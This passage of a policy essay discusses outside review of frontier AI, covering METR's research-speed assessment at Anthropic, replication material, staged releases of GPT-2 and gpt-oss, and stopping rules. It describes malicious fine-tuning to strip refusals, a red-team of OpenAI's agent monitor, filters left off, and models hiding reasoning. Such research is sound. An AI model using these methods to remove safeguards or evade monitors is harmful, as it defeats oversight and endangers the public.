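METR's doubts became public 83 days after the report. The delay mattered because the threshold exists to give early warning. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring all of its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. An owner in this position could publish its best estimate of the speed-up, the range of uncertainty and the baseline, even if it has to withhold the reasons for the speed-up. Competitors would learn little from these three numbers, but readers would know how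 close the decision was.

METR gave another section of the August report a much lighter check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report, without the wider access METR had for automated research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and its conclusions stayed the same.

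### The chemical and biological chapter

SecureBio's review, which it can't publish without Anthropic's approval, covers the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The chapter contains an example of why reviewers need incident records as well as descriptions of safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these didn't run on the 133 million chats its contractors had with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts that Anthropic discovered the gap only later and then revised a past risk rating.

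A reviewer who had only read how the classifiers work, or tested them on sample questions, would have missed this, because the classifiers could have passed every test and still protected none of those chats. A better check is to compare the number of chats with the number of classifier records for each group of users, since any large difference shows traffic that the classifiers did not filter. Larch's owner can include both counts in its package without revealing any questions, answers or filtering rules.

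SecureBio could also ask how Anthropic searched the unfiltered chats for misuse, how many it examined, and what it found. The number of chats alone doesn't show how much harm was possible, because contractors may have had little opportunity or reason to misuse the models. If the chats are too sensitive to publish, SecureBio could report the search method and the number of suspicious cases, and share the details with a government agency.

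## Sharing training code and other replication material

Test results can't answer every question about a model's risks. Someone who wants to know why Larch flatters its users, or whether its owner is improving its models faster each year, may need the training code, settings and logs. A competitor would want the same material, so before sharing it, the owner has to work out how much it would help someone reproduce the model.

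### What it takes to rebuild a model

Each kind of replication material spares a rebuilder a different part of the work.

| Item | Work it saves | What the rebuilder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choosing the number of layers, their width and how they connect | Everything the model learns in training |
| Training code | Writing software that divides the work among thousands of chips and recovers from failures | Similar chips, or time to adapt the code |
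| Settings | Trial runs to find how large each adjustment to the weights should be | Similar data, because good settings for one collection may be poor for another |
| Data mixture | Experiments on how much code, mathematics and ordinary web text to include | The texts themselves |
| Training logs | Guessing whether a run is on course | Money to restart a run that isn't |

An open-weight release reveals the architecture, because software needs a description of a model's structure to run it. The data mixture is useful only to someone who has enough text of each kind. Suppose the owner trained Larch on 15 trillion tokens, a tenth of them computer code. A competitor with 300 billion tokens of good code would have to train on them five times or use less code.

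Computing power is a bigger obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so Larch needed 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. An NVIDIA H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ per second in training. The run would therefore take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or about a month and a half on 4,000 chips, and cost $8.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. Failed experiments, data, post-training and salaries would add to the cost.

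The rebuilder also needs skilled staff, because large runs often break down. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Good training code restarts the run with little lost work. The owner's logs help the rebuilder notice mistakes early. If the new model's error stops matching the log after 1% of the run, the rebuilder can stop after spending only $88,000.

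Even a model rebuilt with all this material wouldn't be an exact copy of Larch. Chips working in parallel add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding errors, and these small differences grow during training. The rebuilt model would probably have similar abilities, but it might not share Larch's rarer faults. A researcher who found a fault in it would still have to check whether Larch has it too.

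### The 2019 replication of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text. That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own model of the same size, with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI released the original in November.

The students put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google gave them as credits. They took the model's structure from OpenAI's paper and adapted the training code of Grover, a model that other researchers had built to write and detect fake news. OpenAI had not published its data but had said it came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so the students collected a similar set of pages. They said that they had no previous experience with language models and that their model's results were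 roughly comparable to those OpenAI had reported.

OpenAI's secrecy about its code and data therefore delayed a replication by about six months. The cost of training then fell quickly, and in July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model of about this size in 24 hours on eight rented chips for $672.

GPT-2 is a poor guide to how long secrecy would protect a model like Larch. Two students could find a sponsor for the $50,000 they needed to rebuild GPT-2, but few universities could pay $8.8 million for one training run. Those most likely to rebuild such a model today are companies and governments, which can pay for the chips. The owner's code and settings would save them more than OpenAI's would have saved the students, because each failed run costs so much more.

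### Reasons for withholding and disclosing

A trade secret is worth more to a recipient with a larger budget. A method that reduces the computing needed for training by a fifth would save about $1.8 million on Larch, but it would save $200 million for a competitor that spends $1 billion on training. A university would gain little from the method, so an owner who shares it with a university would mainly worry that it might leak.

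Misuse is a weaker reason for withholding replication material than for withholding weights. Anyone who rebuilds a model can leave out the safeguards, but few criminals have the 4,000 chips needed, and after an open-weight release they could download Larch instead. A hostile government that has the chips but lacks the experience is a greater danger.

Owners also argue that disclosure would speed up AI development elsewhere and leave everyone less time to make new models safe. This would harm people outside the company, so a confidentiality agreement that compensates the owner for lost sales wouldn't be enough. But outsiders can't easily test this argument, because a company that cared only about profit would withhold the same material.

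One reason to disclose training code and other replication material is to let researchers check claims about training, for instance by having the owner repeat a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint. Because of rounding errors, the result won't exactly match the next checkpoint the owner saved. An auditor can have the stretch repeated twice, measure how much the two results differ, and check whether the owner's checkpoint differs from them by about the same amount. A much larger difference would need an explanation.

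Sharing this material can also help researchers find the causes of bad behaviour. Islam and Zaman cite an experiment in which changes to pre-training still affected models after they had all gone through the same post-training. A researcher who saw only Larch's post-training records might therefore never find out why it flatters people. Islam and Zaman also cite evidence that removing duplicate texts makes a model repeat less of its training data. Someone investigating a leak of private text from Larch would want to know whether the owner had removed duplicates.

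Replication material also makes research easier to repeat. Other scientists can repeat a measurement with only the finished model, but with the data, code and checkpoints they can also change one part of the training and see whether the result changes.

### What researchers have done with OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo language models with their training data, code, checkpoints and logs. In 2024, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues used OLMo checkpoints to study how models learn facts. They added invented facts to the training data and continued the training. Each time a fact appeared, the model became slightly more likely to state it correctly, but this gain then partly faded. It faded faster in models trained on duplicated texts. The team couldn't have compared early and late stages of training with only the finished weights.

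In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues used the checkpoints to show that more pre-training can make a model harder to adapt. They gave the same further training to two versions of an OLMo model with a billion weights. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than an earlier checkpoint pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. Outside researchers could not have made this comparison if the developer had released only the final model.

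The institute has also built OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. If OLMo makes a false claim, a researcher can see whether the same words were in its training data. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, but it gives the researcher a lead to investigate.

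OLMo's documentation still has gaps. Islam and Zaman found that OLMo 3, unlike OLMo 2, didn't meet their indicators for naming the computing provider or for explaining which other models it depended on. None of the 41 releases they examined met all 24 indicators. They judged only the documents and didn't try to rebuild any models, so "reproducible" in their study means that someone could reasonably try to rebuild the model.

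Research on OLMo can show how training affects language models in general, but not what is happening inside a company whose best models are private.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR investigated how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters because a large speed-up could make dangerous abilities appear suddenly. METR's staff did the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text. METR published its findings on 5 November.

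Anthropic provided a good deal of staff time. METR worked most closely with two researchers who, it believes, know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. The two researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a broad list of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which included:

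- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that AI agents spent on them;
- historical data on how efficiently the company trained its models;
- the computing power used for training in different fields;
- staff numbers, and which people were responsible for which advances;
- staff surveys, amounts of code written, and spending on AI agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

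Much of this would help a competitor. Anthropic refused a small number of requests, and METR described its flow of information as relatively narrow, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR's main estimate is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view but still disagreed about some of the evidence. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

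A narrower measurement supports the estimate. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. This interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index, while the range of 1.3 to 3 reflects METR's overall judgement.

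The calculation included three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and that METR attributes the difference to the newer models.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If this means 80% of the increase from the old pace to twice the old pace, then without AI, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025.

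Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's speed. The two numbers could both be right. Suppose AI does 55 hours of a 100-hour project 12 times as fast, while the other 45 hours are spent waiting for experiments. The whole project then takes just under 50 hours, so it goes only about twice as fast.

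The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in other work. Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But some growth rates seem to have risen recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

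METR's report includes a table of the main evidence that it could and could not discuss. Its public findings already show how unevenly the evidence reached readers:

| Evidence METR saw | What it told the public |
|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | Progress on the index is 1.9 times as fast, with the interval |
| Training compute | Faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration |
| Possible limits on further progress | It saw no significant limit in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis |
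| Staff polls | Users of the best model reported 12-fold productivity |
| Interviews | AI mostly assists researchers, with early signs of important work done on its own |
| Full description of the data | Only a summary, because Anthropic redacted the rest |

The missing analysis of limits is a serious loss for anyone trying to forecast Anthropic's progress. METR changed its mind about those limits several times as it received more detailed information, and it still isn't confident in its view. Readers can't tell which information led to those changes or whether they would have drawn the same conclusion.

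### The dispute over the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

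Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right choice and said it was still weighing the arguments. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

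METR responds that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should for questions this important. Much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledges that readers can't assess this evidence themselves, compare it with evidence from elsewhere, or reach their own conclusions. The redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

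McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a passage that explains which training methods worked. It doesn't show that every cut was necessary, and nobody outside the two organisations can check. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy, because it planned to sell shares to the public later that month. But it didn't stop METR from publishing its unwelcome view that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

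This assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, and McCandlish says the work began well before Anthropic committed to the programme. The terms also differed, because Anthropic can require METR's embedded team to remove only narrow categories of information agreed in advance. The November redactions therefore aren't evidence of how Anthropic will treat the embedded team's reports, but they show why the categories need to be narrow.

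Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but prefers the redacted report to none. He supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full version from Anthropic. Members of Congress could then question the evidence without giving it to competitors, as long as they kept it secret. Outsiders have few other ways to get such information. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Some recent laws require companies to disclose more, but mainly about other subjects.

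### When the best evidence of risk is also a trade secret

The dispute shows that material useful to a competitor can also be the best evidence of a risk. Evaluators have had the same problem elsewhere. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions, CNA reports.

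The rule for items that fit two categories would put such evidence under the stricter conditions for replication material. This protects the secret but keeps the evidence from most people who want to judge the risk. How serious this is depends on the question they are trying to answer.

Readers need scores and dates to find out how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and these reveal little about the company's methods. METR published the resulting growth rate with a confidence interval, so evidence about the pace can be at least partly separated from the methods. A competitor would still learn that large gains are possible, but Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was speeding up its work.

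The cause of the improvement is much harder to separate from sensitive information. To judge whether AI is responsible for 80% of the improvement, a reader would want to know which advances mattered, who made them, and what the AI contributed. An honest answer would reveal the methods that worked. A forecast has the same problem, because it depends on whether the company is running out of data, chips or ideas, which would be highly valuable information to a competitor.

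Other risks involve no such conflict. Researchers can count how often Larch recommends men for interviews without seeing its training code, and a biological-misuse evaluator can measure what Larch does after fine-tuning without knowing how the owner trained it. The categories mostly fail when the danger comes from the development process, as with AI that speeds up research or a model that learns in training to hide its reasoning.

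### Substitutes for handing the material over

Suppose Larch's owner claims it never penalised the model for the content of its reasoning. The training code and logs could support this claim, but the owner doesn't want to give anyone a copy. It can use several substitutes, which differ in how much the reviewer must take on trust.

**Reading on site.** The owner lets a reviewer read and search the code on a company computer and take away only notes that the owner has checked. The reviewer looks for every place where the code scores Larch's answers, then compares those places with the logs to see which versions of the code the owner used. At 200 lines an hour, reading 100,000 lines would take 500 hours, so the reviewer needs good search tools and an engineer to answer questions. OpenAI lists source code among the materials its new assessors can receive, but some of the assessors' projects last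 only weeks.

Short visits can still be productive if the task is narrow. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. But they were trying to make the system fail, which is easier than establishing that something never happened during months of training.

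**Written assurances.** The owner can instead state in writing that it never penalised the model's reasoning, and name the employee who checked. This reveals no code and takes little of the reviewer's time. OpenAI gave METR assurances of this kind for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato explained that the published report left out some of the assurance checklist's specific language, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report, but said that none of this affected the conclusions.

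An assurance such as "We did not train on the reasoning" might mean that no program ever scored the reasoning, or only that nobody meant to influence it. A reviewer who can't publish the exact statement should at least explain whether the owner ruled out all scoring or only deliberate influence. An honest assurance can also be wrong, as in 2025, when Anthropic first told METR that training pressure on its model's reasoning was negligible. An assurance is therefore most useful when the reviewer can check part of it, for example by choosing ten training runs at random and reading their logs.

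The owner could publish summary measures, such as the number of training runs in which a program scored the reasoning, out of the total. For research speed, it could report how much computing power it needs each quarter to reach a fixed test score, with the first quarter set at 100. A series of 100, 80 and 64 would show a 20% reduction each quarter without revealing the method or the budget.

A summary's reliability depends on the data behind it. METR thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Someone who saw only the survey's headline result couldn't have discovered most of these problems.

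Summaries can also hide a decision to withhold something. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that the public could see only in summary. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR didn't review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. An owner that publishes a summary should therefore list the records behind it and let a reviewer recalculate the figures.

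The reviewer compares the full and public versions of a report and tells readers how much the conclusion depends on the redacted part, as METR did for Anthropic's 2025 risk report. The redactions in the published GPT-5 report didn't affect its conclusions, but those in the November assessment removed most of the best evidence, so readers can trust the GPT-5 report more easily.

Larch's owner should start with a written assurance, because it takes little effort and gives the reviewer a precise claim to test. If the claim matters to a release decision, the reviewer should then read the relevant code and a random sample of logs on site. Summary measures are better for questions about quantities, such as the speed of research. Whichever method the owner chooses, the reviewer needs the right to publish a statement such as "We read the scoring code and the logs of ten of 200 training runs. None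 of the ten runs penalised the model's reasoning. The owner removed our description of the code, so readers can't check whether we overlooked another form of pressure."

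## Ordering the stages and making the release decision

Larch's owner still has to decide in what order to open the categories of information to the researchers who need them, and which findings would make it postpone the open-weight release. It should decide both before any results arrive, because a company that has already promised customers a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

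### Choosing the order

The owner should take the steps it can undo, such as opening an API account, before the ones it can't, such as publishing the weights. Most other disclosures can be only partly undone, because a reviewer whose login is cancelled still remembers the training code.

Several steps are about equally easy to undo, so the owner also has to consider how long each takes and which depend on others. Reviewers should get the evaluation results and data documentation before the model, so they can see what the owner hasn't tested. The slowest test should start as early as possible, even if it needs deeper access than the others. If Larch's owner ran the data search and the hiring study first and left the six-week biology test until last, the most important findings would arrive just before the launch. The owner doesn't need to share training code until a question requires it.

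Each stage also needs a question whose answer could change what the owner does.

| Stage | Question | Result that would hold up an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-analysis material for reviewers | Has the owner tested for the dangers that matter? | A serious danger that nobody has tested for |
| Research API | How does the model behave with its safeguards on? | A harmful bias that the owner hasn't repaired |
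| Fine-tuning on the owner's servers | What could someone do with an altered model? | A score above the agreed limit, or one that is still rising |
| Training code and logs, read on site | Could something in training have misled the tests? | Signs that the owner trained the model on the test questions |
| Open-weight release | Is the remaining risk acceptable if nobody can withdraw the model? | Any unresolved result from the rows above |

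A bad result should usually stop the release but not the remaining tests. Larch already has customers, so its owner needs to know about its other faults whether or not the weights are ever released.

### Writing a stopping rule

A stopping rule is a written statement of which results would stop or delay the next step. For each test, the owner should write down:

- what the evaluator will measure, and the limit;
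- when the test counts as unfinished;
- who applies the rule and who may change it;
- what the owner will do if the result is over the limit.

For the biology test, Larch's owner could write: "We will not publish the weights if the best fine-tuned version scores higher than the biologists' average on the same questions. If the score is still rising when the test ends, we will extend the test."

A developer could quietly change a rule that only its staff have seen. Discussing thresholds that OpenAI had kept private, METR (2025) suggests that a developer should ideally publish its thresholds and not adjust them for each new model. It accepts that this is difficult when new tests are introduced. As a compromise, the developer could update its thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that relies on them.

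Sometimes the test is wrong. METR describes a biology test that made models look more capable than they were, until OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. A sensible rule allows such corrections if the owner explains them publicly and applies the new version to all the models being compared. It shouldn't allow the owner to raise the limit after seeing the score.

### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 was an early trial of staged release. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI first released a small version without the training data because it wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. It published the larger versions over the following nine months.

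| Month in 2019 | Number of weights | Credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from researchers at Cornell University, one of four outside partners whose work OpenAI describes in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). They asked about 200 people per model how credible they found news stories that GPT-2 had written. MIT Technology Review reported that, on average, readers took GPT-2's stories for genuine news almost as often as New York Times articles.

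OpenAI considered the last increase, 0.19 points, small, which made it more willing to publish the largest version. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance in a survey of this size. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), which describes a survey on the same three sizes of GPT-2, also notes that the researchers surveyed people about each size on a different date. The small gap is weak reassurance anyway, because readers already found the 774-million-parameter version convincing.

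Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four extremist ideologies and showed that it could produce propaganda for them. OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. At that rate, it would still miss about 50,000 of every million posts the model generated, and OpenAI thought websites would also need other methods.

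In August, OpenAI said that its partners' findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the largest version. It didn't say which findings would be enough, so readers can't tell how close the Middlebury study came to stopping the release. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had released larger language models since August, and two students had published their own replication of GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

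OpenAI concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating, though it was judging its own experiment. The partners did replace guesses about misuse with measurements. However, OpenAI couldn't undo any of the four stages, because each one put another set of weights online. If the 355-million-parameter version had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could only have withheld the next two versions.

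### Stable Diffusion, 2022

Stability AI chose a better order for Stable Diffusion, with hosted access before the weights, but lost control of the timing when the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman sees this as a sign that owners need to guard against leaks during a staged release. Twelve days would have been too short for most substantial research on a system's effects on society, which she estimates generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years.

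An owner can include a plan for leaks in its stopping rule. Larch's owner could promise to tell its researchers the same day, ask them for any urgent findings, and let them finish their tests. The findings would still help people defend against misuse. The owner shouldn't treat a leak as permission to publish the weights, because an official release comes with instructions and support and reaches many more people.

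### gpt-oss, 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It first attacked the larger one itself to find out how dangerous other people could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what openly available models can do in biology.

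For biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain how OpenAI tested for this with what they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then did what this attacker might do:

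1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them.
2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. These included laboratory instructions into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text.
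4. They compared the results with o3, human experts and other open-weight models.

Retraining made a large difference in biology. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' rough baseline of 20%. It still scored below the median expert's 42% at finding mistakes in published laboratory instructions. Retraining helped little in cybersecurity. The model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level exercises and couldn't complete any simulated attack on a whole network without help.

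OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". The retrained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and only one point higher on the remaining test, so OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it was also below "High". On SecureBio's separate tests, the two models scored about the same on average.

This reasoning relied heavily on one test. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, the test on mistakes in published laboratory instructions. If ProtocolQA was unreliable, the case for calling o3 safe enough was much weaker, and so was the case for gpt-oss.

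#### Comparing it with models already available

The answer to OpenAI's second question changed during the project. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on SecureBio's tests. Then two stronger open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance the field.

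The comparison was fairly cautious in one respect, because OpenAI didn't retrain the competing models and so probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them. But a standard that depends on what others have released gets looser with every release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could make open models very dangerous without any one release standing out. They therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

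They also say their tests might have missed some of the model's ability because their training sets were small, their tools were fairly simple, and they didn't restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises. Needing that many attempts might deter someone attacking a live system, where repeated failures attract attention, but it would be a smaller obstacle for someone searching public code for weaknesses on their own computer.

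#### What the reviewers changed

Before publishing the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. According to METR, the results and transcripts they first saw came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model. OpenAI took their comments into account when it ran its experiments on gpt-oss. The reviewers could therefore improve the method before it produced the main results, but they didn't check those results before giving their advice.

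OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and could be carried out within 14 business days. This kept the project moving but ruled out slower improvements, however important. OpenAI didn't ask METR to judge the model as a whole or whether to release it.

METR made 17 recommendations and later recorded what had happened to them:

| Subject | Recommended | Carried out |
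|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

Some of OpenAI's changes were substantial. It added training data on faulty laboratory instructions, wrote a new test whose material wasn't available online, and reported refusals separately from failures. This made its low scores more believable.

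OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers called highly urgent. It explained why it rejected the other three urgent ones. For example, one reviewer wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave it the same information.

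The two organisations' counts don't match. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight. METR also labelled only six of its recommendations highly urgent. OpenAI's count of urgent recommendations therefore leaves six for the other reviewers, who made only five recommendations of any kind. OpenAI may have split or relabelled some recommendations. Owners can avoid this confusion by numbering every recommendation and publishing a reply beside it.

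The most important disagreement was about the stopping rule. METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI listed this request as carried out, but METR considered it only partly met. OpenAI first described its decision as a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't disclose them or explain how it had registered them, so outsiders can't check whether gpt-oss passed OpenAI's own test.

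METR published its account in October under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft paper and the published version. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but the comparison would have helped readers see what the review had changed.

OpenAI got outside advice early enough to use it, and told readers which urgent advice it had rejected. Z.AI describes a similar order of stages for GLM-5.3 in 2026 but doesn't report what its partners found.

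### Testing in stages before open release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that some future models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. It recommends that developers rigorously assess the risks before deciding, including the risk that someone fine-tunes or otherwise alters the model to misuse it. In the meantime, developers could release the model in stages and give researchers and auditors structured access. Developers who withhold the weights could still publish them later if better safeguards or a better-prepared society made the model safe to release.

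The main reason for this caution is that owners can't repair an open model the way they can repair one on their own servers. If Larch's owner publishes a corrected version, people who want to exploit the fault can keep using the old one.

Seger and colleagues also want developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on standards for when each component is safe to release. They want these standards to cover combinations of components, since two components can be more dangerous together than apart. They expect that some companies won't follow voluntary standards and that governments will need to enforce them.

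Seger and colleagues themselves raise the objection that watching people use a hosted model doesn't show what they will do with a copy they can alter. On the long biology questions for gpt-oss, for example, a test of the released version alone would have produced a score of zero. An owner can answer much of the objection by retraining the model privately before deciding, but not all of it, because people will combine an open model with tools and data that nobody has thought of yet. A period of hosted use is still worthwhile for finding ordinary faults and seeing what kinds of misuse people attempt.

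Another objection is that delay helps companies already ahead. It restricts access for a time, so it raises the same worry about concentrated power as structured access does. Larch's owner could keep selling API access for months while smaller firms waited for the weights. The testing is also expensive. A university that wants to release a model probably can't spend a million dollars to imitate an attacker, as a large company can.

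This objection is much stronger against a delay without an end date. A company can answer part of it by naming the date when it will either release the weights or explain why not, and by giving independent researchers access in the meantime. It can also let someone else choose those researchers, such as the neutral "staged release board" proposed in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Auditors would have less reason to fear losing their early access if they published unflattering results. The cost of testing is harder to deal with, and small developers would probably need public money or shared testing services.

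### How much a clean result is worth

A test that finds nothing should make an owner less worried, but how much less depends on how often the test misses a real danger. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that before testing, there is a 10% chance that Larch would be seriously dangerous if released. The test also gives a false alarm for 10% of safe models. Imagine 1,000 models like Larch, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe:

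| | Deep test, catches 80% | Shallow test, catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with a clean result | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models with a clean result | 810 | 810 |
| All models with a clean result | 830 | 870 |
| Chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous | 20/830 = 2.4% | 60/870 = 6.9% |

In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *s* the share of dangerous models it catches and *f* the share of safe models that set off a false alarm, the chance of danger after a clean result is:

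*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If the owner will release Larch only if the chance of serious danger is below 5%, a clean result from the deep test is enough to allow release, but a clean result from the shallow test isn't. With these numbers, a test has to catch at least 57.4% of dangerous models for a clean result to allow release. An owner that can offer only shallow access before its launch date therefore knows in advance that even a clean result won't justify the release.

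A second shallow test might help, but similar tests tend to miss the same things. If the two tests missed dangerous models independently, only 36 of the 100 would pass both, along with 729 safe ones, and a model that passed both would have a 4.7% chance of being dangerous. But if the second evaluator also only asks questions through the API, it will probably overlook an ability that appears only after fine-tuning, so the owner would gain more from a different kind of test.

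An alarm doesn't prove danger either. The deep test would raise 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so only 47% of the models it flagged would be dangerous. The owner should investigate further before abandoning the release or dismissing the alarm.

The answer depends heavily on the estimated chance of danger before testing. If that estimate were 20%, a clean result from the deep test would lower it to 5.3%, and the owner still couldn't release Larch. If it were 5%, a clean result from the shallow test would lower it to 3.4%, which would be enough. An owner that wants to publish can therefore get the answer it wants by choosing a low initial estimate, which is a good reason to have outsiders estimate it too.

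The share of dangerous models that a test catches is also hard to know, because experiments with planted faults may not show how well the test finds real ones.

The calculation also leaves out:

- how much harm a dangerous model would do, since a 2.4% chance of many deaths is worse than a 6.9% chance of more spam;
- the benefits of release, and how much Larch adds to models that anyone can already download;
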